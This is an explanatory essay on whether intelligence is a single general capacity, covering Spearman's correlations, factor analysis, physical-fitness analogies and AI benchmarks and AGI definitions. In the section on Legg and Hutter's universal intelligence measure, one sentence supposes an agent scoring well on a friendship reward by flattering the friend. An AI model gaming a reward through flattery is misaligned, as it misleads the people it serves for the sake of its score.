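# Is intelligence one general capacity? How to test the claim in people and AI systems, from problem solving to well-being

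## What it would mean for intelligence to be one capacity

General intelligence is the supposed ability that lets a person do well at many different mental tasks. Psychologists have argued since the early twentieth century over whether it exists, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now argue over whether computer programs have something like it. Experimental History's newsletter essay *Why aren't smart people happier?* opens with a definition that many psychologists accept and that, read literally, covers most of life: intelligence is "a very general mental capability" for reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience, and it shows in "figuring out" what to do.

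The phrase "general intelligence" conflates four claims. Below, "test-taker" means any person or AI model that receives a score.

1. Correlation: test-takers who score well on one task tend to score well on others.
2. Common cause: a single underlying ability produces that tendency.
3. Transfer: a test-taker who improves at one task thereby improves at others.
4. Scope: the ability covers everything worth doing well, including things that are not problem solving.

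Each claim needs different evidence. A table of scores is enough to show whether the scores are correlated, but ruling out rival causes takes further work, and only a training experiment can show transfer. Scope is harder still to establish, because someone has to decide what doing well would mean outside a test.

### Spearman's schoolboys

The argument over correlation and its cause goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he compared how boys at an English preparatory school ranked in four subjects, in musical ability and in a listening test where they judged which of two tones was higher. Boys who ranked high in one subject tended to rank high in the others.

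A correlation is a number that expresses how strong such a tendency is. For each boy, let x be the distance between his rank in one subject and the middle rank, and y the same distance in another subject. The correlation is then

r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

where Σ means "add up over all the boys". A boy above the middle in both subjects, or below it in both, adds a positive product to the top line, and a boy who is good at one and poor at the other adds a negative one. The result runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the two sets of ranks agree perfectly, and at 0 standing high in one subject goes with no tendency to stand high or low in the other. These are Spearman's values, before any correction for errors of measurement:

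| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Telling tones apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Telling tones apart | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. The pattern leaves plenty of room for exceptions. The square of 0.70 is 0.49, so only about half of the differences between boys in mathematics go along with their differences in classics. Spearman remarked that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually. The school had only thirty-seven boys, a small sample for a general claim about the mind, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews more than a century of later work and calls the pattern robust across tests, populations and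 cultures.

A general factor, usually written g, is a statistical summary of what the scores on many tests have in common. Researchers compute it from a table like the one above. Each test's loading measures how strongly its scores depend on the factor. Spearman's estimates of this dependence, corrected for measurement error, ranged from 0.99 for classics to 0.44 for judging which of two weights was heavier, with mathematics at 0.86 and music at 0.70.

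A general capacity, unlike the factor, is an ability inside the test-taker that makes the scores come out as they do. Spearman moved from the factor to the capacity within the same paper, attributing the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". This wording allows for more than one capacity, because a group of functions need not be a single one. He also wrote that the law needed far more evidence, and he declined to say what the function was. He nevertheless regarded g as more than a statistic and, according to Science News' *Essence of g*, thought that it tapped a "mental energy".

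Krakauer distinguishes the statistic, psychometric g, from its supposed cause, psychological g. The statistic is like a price index, which goes up when most prices go up. The index is useful, but a rise in it doesn't cause bakers to charge more for bread. Something may well be driving all the prices together, but economists have to find it by means other than the index.

### The four claims applied to physical fitness

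Physical fitness is easier to observe than intelligence, and it shows how each of the four claims can hold without the next. Measures of fitness clearly correlate. *Evaluation of Latent Models Assessing Physical Fitness and the Healthy Eating Index* reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.85 among treadmill speed, push-ups, curl-ups and maximum oxygen uptake (the most oxygen a body can use per minute, a standard measure of endurance), and that a single factor fitted all four.

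Running and swimming show the same thing more weakly. Weiss, Valero and colleagues (2024), in *Cycling is the most important predictive split discipline*, analysed 16,611 records of professionals in half-distance triathlons, which consist of a 1.9 km swim, a 90 km ride and a 21.1 km run. Swimming time correlated with finishing time at 0.63 among men and 0.46 among women. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the finishing time includes the swim. But if we use the published averages and spreads to remove the swim from the total, swimming time still correlates with the time for the rest of the race at about 0.5 for men and 0.3 for women, so good swimmers do tend to be faster on land.

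A strong heart could be a common cause that makes triathletes faster both in the water and on the road. Training could also explain the pattern, because triathletes who train for more hours will train more for both and get faster at both, even if nothing in the body connects the two. Age or money for coaching could have a similar effect. Weiss and colleagues had no data on training, so their records fit a single cause and a mixture of causes equally well.

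Even if the heart is the common cause, swimming practice could still fail to improve running. Magel, Foglia and colleagues (1975) found something close to this in *Specificity of swim training on maximum oxygen uptake*. Fifteen male recreational swimmers of college age did interval training in the water for an hour a day, three days a week, for ten weeks, while fifteen others did no training. The trained group's maximum oxygen uptake rose by 380 millilitres per minute when measured in the water, but showed no significant gain on a treadmill. Hearts may differ from person to person in ways that affect every sport, while ten weeks in a pool mostly changes a swimmer's arms and stroke.

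Other studies complicate the example. *Effects of cross-training (1994)*, a review, found that some gains in oxygen uptake transfer between sports, with running carrying over best and swimming perhaps hardly at all. In *Effects of specific versus cross-training on running performance* (1995), a randomised trial, thirty well-trained runners spent eight weeks adding more running, adding swimming or training as before. Those who added running cut their time over 3.2 km by 26.4 seconds and those who added swimming by 13.2, against 5.4 for the rest. Swimming therefore helped, but less than running did. These times improved even though maximum oxygen uptake did not change significantly in any group, so the treadmill result from 1975 does not show that those swimmers would have run no faster. In *High-Intensity Intermittent Swimming Improves Cardiovascular Health Status for Women with Mild Hypertension*,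 swim training raised performance in a shuttle run on land by about 50%, perhaps because people who start out less fit gain from any exercise. The amount of transfer seems to depend on who is training, what they practise and how the researcher measures the result, and similar questions apply to mental training.

A capacity can transfer across many tasks and still be limited in scope. In the study that fitted one factor to four fitness tests, the researchers started with five but dropped flexibility before fitting the factor because it did not correlate with the others. Their general factor of fitness therefore covers only the remaining four. Even a training programme that improved flexibility and performance in every sport would not make people better parents or cooks, and nobody expects it to. People do expect intelligence to help this broadly, because "figuring out what to do" sounds like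 a skill for any occasion.

### What a problem is, and why well-being is a poor fit

Most accounts of intelligence give problem solving a central place, so the definition of a problem matters. In the strict sense, a problem has four parts: a starting point, a goal, a set of permitted steps and a test of success. In chess, the pieces begin on known squares, each player aims at checkmate, the rules fix the legal moves, and both players can see when the game is over. Finding the area of a trapezoid and matching a word to its synonym have the same form.

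Questions on an intelligence test must have settled answers, because an examiner has to be able to mark them. Experimental History bases an objection to Spearman on this. French and mathematics both give pupils questions with settled answers, even though one subject is about words and the other about numbers. If all the tests in a battery (the set of tests that the same test-takers sit) share this feature, then a positive manifold shows only that people differ in their skill at questions of that type, and nothing about their skill at other types.

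Spearman's paper contains a partial reply. At a village school, he asked the two oldest children each to rank their schoolmates by sharpness and common sense out of school. Their rankings correlated at about 0.55 on average with the school's ranking for cleverness, and his corrected estimate of the correlation between common sense and general intelligence was 0.98. Common sense has no answer key, so this looks like evidence that general intelligence extends beyond problems that have one. But the evidence is thin, because it covers only two dozen children and relies on the opinions of two of them. Those two may well have thought a schoolmate sensible because she was known to be quick at lessons.

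Well-being, meaning a life that goes well for the person living it, fits every part of the description of a problem badly. The starting point is unclear because almost any fact about a person's character or circumstances might matter. The goal differs between people and changes as they age. There is no list of permitted steps, since nearly anything a person does could make life better or worse. Success is hard to test because no one else can be sure whether someone is happy, and Experimental History adds that the person is sometimes unsure too. The essay calls such questions poorly defined and treats them as requiring a different skill.

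Whether they do is an empirical question, and the line between the two types is not sharp. Some parts of a good life have the form of a problem, such as an illness with a known treatment or a debt due on a set date. Someone good at solving problems could handle those parts better than other people but be no better at choosing a partner or deciding what to want. The scope claim would then be true of only some parts of life.

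### What a single score for an AI model implies

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and get checkable answers right. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score models. MMLU, for instance, covers general knowledge, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems and HumanEval requires the model to write working code. A developer may report results on a dozen benchmarks when it releases a model, and other organisations combine results from many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives one number per model.

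Krakauer points out that the AI community has debated "general intelligence" largely without the psychological literature, and the meaning of "general" has changed in the process. Psychologists use it for correlations between abilities, while in AI it often refers to how many abilities a system has. When Bubeck and colleagues argued in 2023 that the language model GPT-4 showed sparks of general intelligence, their evidence was that it could solve new tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. This evidence shows that one model has a broad range of abilities, but it would take a correlation across models to establish that models better at mathematics are also better at law. Models' scores could also be correlated across every benchmark in use even if all the models were useless at most human work.

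Readers of a single score may draw conclusions about tasks that no benchmark contained. Suppose a hospital chooses the model with the higher index to summarise patients' notes, although the index includes no such task. The hospital is relying on correlation that extends to this kind of work. A developer who trains a model on mathematics to improve its legal reasoning relies on transfer, and a user who asks the top-scoring model whether to leave a marriage relies on scope. The same index supports these three decisions to very different degrees.

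The cause of the correlation also affects how far one can trust the pattern with new models and new tasks. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of text and that later models are mostly better than earlier ones at everything. Either fact could produce a positive manifold without any general capacity. If differences in release date explained most of the correlation, for example, a high correlation across six years of models would be little help to a buyer comparing two released in the same month.

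## Choosing which tasks count and how much each weighs

Calculating an overall score requires choosing a list of tasks and a weight for each. Suppose system A scores 90 on a writing task and 50 on checking contracts, while system B scores 65 and 70. With equal weights, A leads by 70 to 67.5. With weights of 0.4 for writing and 0.6 for contracts, B leads by 68 to 66. A leads whenever writing gets more than four ninths of the total weight, and whether writing should get that much depends on what the score is for.

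Taking a plain average is still a choice of weights. If an evaluator averages one writing benchmark and two contract benchmarks, contracts get two thirds of the weight. A task left off the list gets zero weight. Capability indices also have weights, even when a statistical model sets them.

If one system beats another on every task, it ranks higher however the evaluator weighs the tasks. This happens more often when scores on different tasks have strong positive correlations (a strong "positive manifold"), so the choice of weights matters less. The ranking could still change if the evaluator added other tasks.

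### Counting every possible task equally

Counting all tasks equally would avoid having to pick them, but all search methods would then do equally well on average. David Wolpert and William Macready showed this in 1997 with their no-free-lunch theorem, which covers methods that look for a good value by checking one point after another, never the same point twice. Each task is one possible way of assigning values to the points, and the average is over all of them.

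An example with three points shows why. Each point holds a 0 or a 1, and the searcher wants to find a 1. There are eight ways to fill the points, and the table shows when each of two searchers finds its first 1.

| Left, middle, right | Searching left to right | Searching right to left |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | never | never |
| 0, 0, 1 | third look | first look |
| 0, 1, 0 | second look | second look |
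| 0, 1, 1 | second look | first look |
| 1, 0, 0 | first look | third look |
| 1, 0, 1 | first look | first look |
| 1, 1, 0 | first look | second look |
| 1, 1, 1 | first look | first look |

Each searcher succeeds on the first look in four cases, on the second in two, and on the third in one, and fails in one. The other four possible orders give the same counts. Choosing the next point based on what the last one held doesn't help either, because if the first point holds a 0, four possibilities remain, and each of the unseen points holds a 1 in two of them.

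The usual reply is that real problems aren't drawn uniformly from all possible functions. If the point on the right always held a 1, searching from the right would succeed at the first look, while searching from the left would take 1.75 looks on average. The advantage of knowing such a pattern grows quickly with the number of points. There are about 10^30 ways to fill a row of a hundred points with 0s and 1s, and only 200 of them change value at most once. Many real questions are of this rare kind, such as which settings on a heater are warm enough. Someone who knows this can work out all hundred values in eight looks, by repeatedly halving the stretch where the change must be. Under a uniform draw, they could look at ninety-nine points and still know nothing about the hundredth. Wolpert and Macready themselves stressed that a method does well by fitting the problems it will be used on.

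Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorem against some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with at least the breadth of human ability. They argue that no system could meet a definition that covers everything computable. They also argue that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each. This second argument is separate from the theorem, which holds however much energy a searcher has, and it assumes that energy spent on one task doesn't help with the others. Both arguments give reason to doubt that a system could excel at everything, but they leave open how broad a system can be on tasks that share some structure.

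### Giving simple tasks more weight

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), kept every computable task on the list but gave more weight to the simple ones. Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, meaning a program that answers the agent's actions with new observations and rewards. A game of chess against a fixed opponent would be one.
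- Σ means "add up over all environments that a computer could run".
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale that stops at 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment of ten bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of eleven bits a weight of 1/2,048.

These weights replace the no-free-lunch theorem's assumption that all problems are equally likely. An agent that picks up simple patterns quickly scores higher than one that doesn't, because simple environments make up most of the total weight.

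Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that turning the measure into a usable test would take more work. Goldfeder and colleagues add that no finite system could perform well across so large a set of environments. That is a good reason not to make a perfect score the goal of AI research, but a measure can rank agents even if none comes close to a perfect score.

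The more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language, so the formula needs a reference machine, a particular computer on which to measure program length. Suppose there are only two environments, chess and poker. On one machine, chess takes 2 bits and poker takes 3, and on another, chess takes 3 and poker takes 2 (real programs would be far longer). Agent P expects a reward of 0.9 at chess and 0.2 at poker, and agent Q expects 0.3 and 0.9. P wins by 0.25 to 0.19 on the first machine, and Q wins by 0.26 to 0.16 on the second. Changing the reference machine reverses the ranking, just as changing the weights did for systems A and B.

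A well-known theorem limits the difference in program lengths between two machines to a constant that is the same for all environments. But a constant of 100 bits still allows a weight to change by a factor of 2^100. Jan Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), proved that for any agent a computer can run, however foolish, some reference machine puts it close to the top of the scale. They called the measure "entirely subjective", even though Hutter had helped propose it. An evaluator who rejects a machine because its weights look silly is choosing weights by judgement, even if, as a defender could argue, such machines are contrived and ordinary programming languages would mostly give similar weights.

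The measure also counts only what someone can express as a reward, so any part of a good life that can't be expressed this way has no weight. Chess is easy to include, because the reward can be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. To include friendship, the environment's designer would have to choose a number to stand for it, perhaps the friend's rating of the agent, and an agent could then score well by flattering the friend.

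### Measuring how efficiently a test-taker learns

Practice can raise anyone's score on a known list of tasks, and AI developers can give a model more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime. François Chollet, an AI researcher, therefore proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to measure how efficiently a test-taker acquires skills. Much simplified, the contribution of each task is

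value of the task × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the test-taker knew or could do at the start. Experience is the practice it then received, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test differs from that practice. Two students might get the same mark in Portuguese, one after 100 hours of lessons and the other after 400. If they started with the same priors, the first is more intelligent by this measure. But if she grew up speaking Spanish, her priors might explain the whole difference.

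Chollet's idea seems closer to what people mean when they call someone quick than a table of scores does. It is harder to apply to a language model, whose experience includes much of the internet and whose developer may not disclose the rest. Chollet designed his test, ARC, to limit the advantage of practice. In each puzzle, the test-taker must infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples made of coloured grids.

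Chollet's formula averages over a range of tasks and includes a value for each, so someone still has to choose the tasks and their weights. Chollet makes this choice openly. He wants to compare AI with people, whose intelligence he considers general only "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but "general" doesn't have to mean "unlimited", just as a general hospital treats many conditions but only in people.

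### Ten human abilities at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, which psychologists built from a century of studies of how test scores correlate. The model has the general factor g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems below it, and more than eighty narrow abilities below those.

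One version of the map has sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six that are physical or sensory and formed their ten from the rest. The excluded abilities include smell and touch, while vision and hearing stayed in. Each of the ten is worth 10 points out of 100. These are the scores for two of OpenAI's models:

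| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

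The figures date from October 2025, and evaluators would have to test later models separately. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. But its total depends on the weights. GPT-5 would get 100 if only mathematics counted and 0 if only memory storage did. The claim that it was 57% of the way to AGI therefore depends on weighting all ten abilities equally.

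The tasks within each ability are also weighted. Planning is worth one point, the same as speed at moving a mouse pointer. Avoiding invented facts is worth four, and so is induction, which means discovering a rule from examples. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they weighted the ten abilities equally to favour breadth and that other schemes could be reasonable.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same model of human abilities but uses a very different scheme. It gives half the weight to the average of four kinds of reasoning (quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal) and the other half to a single sensory and motor domain. A program without a body that reasoned perfectly but scored zero in that domain would get 0.5 out of 1. The scale of Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out motor skill and touch, so a program without a body could in principle reach 100%.

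Adding up the points gives a system credit for some abilities even when it lacks one that general intelligence may require. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines an AI system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories. Its speed earns 9 points towards AGI, yet Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions could be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues make much the same objection to their own total. They write that a system with a total score of 90% and no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

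They also compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, but *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that their total is an arithmetic mean, in which a strong score makes up for a weak one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because it scored zero for storage. That seems too harsh for a model that many people found useful. A long context window (the text a model can take into account at once) can partly substitute for missing memory, though Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as an expensive workaround that fails on tasks lasting days or weeks. How far one ability can replace another depends on the work, so no single averaging rule suits every use.

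The list's human origin is an advantage because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes in its audit of AGI definitions, psychologists had settled the structure beforehand, so a developer can't pass by excelling at a convenient subset. The audit also notes that a system can have this sort of breadth by covering the ten domains, even if it can't cope with new conditions.

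But a list made for people may be a poor guide to what matters in a machine. An adult who got full marks in mathematics but couldn't form new memories would be a neurological case, so the designers of ordinary intelligence tests had little reason to decide how heavily to penalise that combination. GPT-5 had that combination, and it was the main thing a user needed to know about the model.

### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

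Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that evaluators stop trying to measure the intelligence of AI models and measure generality instead. They separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI. The first, generality, is that a good system does well across a wide range of tasks. Stability is the assumption that a fixed set of tasks can represent the range, and realism is the assumption that a single real capacity produces the performance. They keep only generality, which they define as

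E(M) = average of f(M, t), with tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(M, t) is model M's performance on task t, scored from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability that each task will come up.

Part of their case is that models rank differently on ARC than on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is a reason not to choose a chatbot by its ARC score, but a common capacity could still affect both results alongside other things, such as a pleasant style.

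They also offer a thought experiment about three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first engineer optimises for all three sports, the second optimises for handball and badminton only, and the third tries to model a general "athletic intelligence". In the story, the first robot succeeds, the second fails at polo, and the third fails because no single capacity can meet the sports' conflicting demands. But the first engineer, unlike the second, knew that polo would be included. The third robot's failure rests on the assumption that the sports' demands conflict, which the correlations among people's fitness scores give some reason to doubt.

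The thought experiment does show that one can aim for breadth without believing in a single capacity. But an evaluator still needs Q, a list of tasks with weights. Writing Q as a probability gives the evaluator a definite question to answer, namely how often each kind of task will come up. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patients' notes could count last month's notes by type, but there is no such record for AI in general.

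An average can also hide a lack of breadth. A model that scores 100 on one task and 0 on another has the same average as a model that scores 50 on both. Dhar and colleagues see the difficulty and propose to plot success against the difficulty of the tasks, so that a model that fails at easy tasks looks different from one that fails at hard ones. They then give a second measure of generality, 1/S, where S is the spread of this curve:

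S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

In this formula h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the success rate at that difficulty, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks on which the model succeeds. The measure can rate a model as less general than another even when it can do everything the other can and more. If one model solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond, and another does the same up to difficulty 2, S² is 1/12 for the first and 8/12 for the second. The weaker model then gets a generality of about 3.5 and the stronger one about 1.2. The measure would at least need to be paired with a separate measure of ability. It also needs a single scale of difficulty for all tasks, so someone would have to decide how hard a legal question is compared with a proof.

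Their argument for testing on many tasks is more convincing. If evaluators draw tasks independently from the task distribution Q, the typical error in the average score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so it is about half as large with a hundred tasks as with twenty-five. But benchmarks are rarely independent draws, because researchers tend to build them from tasks whose answers are easy to mark. Adding more tasks of the same kind still leaves the other kinds untested.

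### The dispute over whether general intelligence exists

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

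Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)", and that human brains and AI foundation models approximate such systems. He was more impressed that people had invented chess, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, than troubled that they play it imperfectly.

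LeCun had held this view for years, and *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes an earlier version, in which he considers the nerve fibres that come out of one eye. There are about a million of them, and if each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals. There are then 2^(2^1,000,000) yes-or-no rules for sorting those signals, just as three points gave 2^3 ways to place the 0s and 1s. A brain could learn only a tiny fraction of these rules.

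The count is right, but it applies to every physical system. By this standard neither a person nor a thermostat is general, so the word can't distinguish them. Hassabis's standard has the opposite fault, because even a home computer from the 1980s could compute anything computable given enough memory and time. People stand out for how much they learn with the time and memory they have, and we can compare that only across a chosen range of tasks.

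In February 2026 Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues set out their position at greater length in the paper that uses the no-free-lunch theorem against AGI. They answer Hassabis that, even if brains are roughly equivalent to an idealised computer, limits of memory, time and attention leave them able to handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They even say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is not objectively good at chess but only good for a human, and that writing a program that beats him is no longer difficult. That programs can beat Carlsen shows that human skill at chess is far from the possible maximum. It is weak evidence about the breadth of human ability, since Carlsen could also learn to cook or drive, while the program only plays chess.

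The paper recommends building specialised systems and combining them where necessary. Its main example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and made large gains because it was designed and trained for that one task. The paper argues that, with a fixed budget, a system that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would probably do worse at each task than a specialist. It acknowledges that learning several tasks together can help when they share structure, so the argument depends on how much structure real tasks share.

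Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's proposal, except that they refuse to call the result general and don't want human performance as the benchmark. They count tasks beyond human ability only if those tasks have utility, which excludes an endless supply of useless ones, but they don't define utility. Economic value and social agreement are among the options they mention, and the system that learns profitable tasks fastest may not be the one that learns fastest what a society wants done.

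## Testing whether scores on different tasks rise together

After choosing a battery of tests, an evaluator can check the correlation claim, which is the easiest of the four to refute. A test that correlates with none of the others shows a limit to the claim, as flexibility did among the fitness tests. A clearly negative correlation would be even stronger evidence against it.

Researchers usually also report how much of the difference between test-takers a general factor explains (say, 50% or 75%), or how many factors a set of tests contains (say, three or eight). These numbers depend partly on choices researchers make during the analysis.

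### From a table of scores to a general factor

The researcher gives every test-taker the same tests and enters the scores in a table, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. Because the tests use different scales, she rescales each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Then she computes the correlation between each pair of columns. Suppose she uses four tests, which make six pairs, and all six correlations are 0.5.

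A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores. The first one uses the weights that spread the test-takers out the most, under the rule that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The four tests in the example are interchangeable, so each gets a weight of 1/2, and the variance of the sum is

(1/2)² × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) = 2.5

The 4 comes from the tests' own variances, and the 12 counts each of the six correlations twice. Statisticians call the result, 2.5, the first eigenvalue of the correlation table. The four tests have a total variance of 4, so the first component accounts for 2.5/4, or 62.5%, of it. The other three components, which are uncorrelated with the first, each have a variance of 0.5.

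Factor analysis starts from a model of how the scores arise:

score on a test = loading × factor + a part peculiar to that test

The peculiar part includes skills that only this test needs and luck on the day. If the peculiar parts are uncorrelated, two tests can correlate only through the factor, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. If the correlation is 0.5 and the loadings are equal, each loading is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71, and the factor explains 50% of the variance.

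The component's share is larger because the component is a sum of actual scores and therefore contains some of each test's peculiar part. For n tests that all correlate at r, the shares are

first component: r + (1 − r)/n

factor: r

When the correlation r between every pair of tests is 0.5, the first component's share of the variance exceeds r by 12.5 percentage points with four tests, 5 with ten and about 1 with forty-four. Even with four uncorrelated tests, the first component would account for 25% of the variance.

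Published shares are often not comparable, for this reason and others. Some researchers divide by the variance that the tests share instead of the total variance, which would give 100% for the factor in the example. Others extract several factors, spread the common variance among them, and report each factor's share. A reader could therefore see 50%, 62.5% and 100% reported for the same four tests.

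Finding a general factor also adds less evidence than it may seem to. When every correlation in a table is positive, the first component must mathematically give every test a positive weight. The general factor then measures how strong the correlations are overall, but the table already contains the evidence that scores on different tasks rise together.

### Deciding how many factors to keep

A table of forty-four tests has forty-four components, and the researcher has to decide how many to keep. The psychologist Henry Kaiser's rule is to keep those with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component should account for more variance than a single test. In the four-test example, the eigenvalues are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the rule keeps one component.

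Kaiser's rule keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, even when they arise by chance. Suppose 60 people take 44 unrelated tests. In a sample this small, some tests will correlate by chance. About 18 of the 44 components will have eigenvalues above 1, and the largest will be about 3.3.

Parallel analysis guards against this. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table, and calculates their eigenvalues. She keeps a real component only if its eigenvalue is larger than its random counterpart of the same rank. With 60 test-takers and 44 tests, an eighth component would need an eigenvalue of about 1.9 to be kept, almost twice what Kaiser's rule requires.

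Parallel analysis can also keep too few factors. Suppose three verbal and three mathematical tests correlate at 0.8 with tests of the same kind and at 0.6 with tests of the other kind. The eigenvalues are 4.4, 0.8 and four of 0.2. Both rules keep only one factor, although the tests fall into two groups. Because the groups correlate strongly, the first factor accounts for most of the variance, and the second eigenvalue, which reflects the difference between the groups, falls below the threshold of 1.

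If the researcher keeps two factors anyway, she can describe them in more than one way. Rotation means redrawing the factors along new axes, much as one could redraw a map with north-east at the top. The correlations that the model predicts stay exactly the same. A popular method called varimax turns the axes until each factor has a few heavy loadings and many light ones, while keeping the factors uncorrelated. For the six tests it gives:

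| | Factor 1, unrotated | Factor 2, unrotated | Factor A, varimax | Factor B, varimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Each mathematical test | 0.84 | −0.32 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Share of variance | 70% | 10% | 40% | 40% |

The unrotated version looks like one general factor and a small leftover, while the varimax version looks like two separate abilities of equal size. An oblique rotation, which lets factors correlate, would give verbal and mathematical factors that correlate at 0.75. All three describe the data equally well, so finding "two uncorrelated factors" can't by itself refute a general factor.

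### How the choice of test-takers and tests changes the result

The same tests can have different correlations in different groups. Suppose the researcher in the four-test example recruits only at a selective university, and that this halves the variance of the general factor but doesn't change the variance peculiar to each test. The variance that any two tests share falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and each test's total variance falls from 1 to 0.75. The correlations drop to 0.33, as does the general factor's share of the total variance. If she instead recruited a more varied group and this doubled the general factor's original variance, the correlations would rise to 0.67.

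Some language models have thousands of times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as others. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that size predicts models' scores so strongly that a general factor mostly reflects size. If this is right, models of similar size should produce a much weaker factor.

Near-duplicate tests also inflate the result. Suppose the researcher adds three close copies of one test to the original four, each correlating at 0.95 with that test and with the other copies. The first component's share rises from 62.5% to 70%, although the battery measures nothing new. The component also reflects the repeated test more than the others. That test and its copies now correlate with the component at 0.95, while the other three tests' correlations with it fall from 0.79 to 0.66.

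Testing much the same thing several times also accounted for a good part of the average correlation in a well-known battery for language models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports an average correlation of 0.73 across twelve tests. Six of them, covering history, general and specialist knowledge, and the meaning of ambiguous sentences, correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.99. If we keep only one of the six, European history, the average correlation among the remaining seven tests is 0.62, which is still a strong positive manifold.

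### What people's scores show

People's scores on a wide range of mental tests correlate at 0.45 to 0.50 on average, according to the studies that Ilić and Gignac cite, and the general factor usually explains 40 to 50% of the variance. Other summaries give figures as high as 60%. Some of that spread comes from mixing results for factors with results for principal components. For example, if ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, a general factor explains 50% of the variance, while the first principal component explains 55%.

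The pattern also appears outside Western schooling. Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham, in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations* (2019), reanalysed 97 sets of scores from 52,340 people. Of these, 71 produced a single factor. Another 23 produced several factors that were correlated enough to yield a general factor above them, and the other three did not yield one. On average, the first factor explained 46% of the variance.

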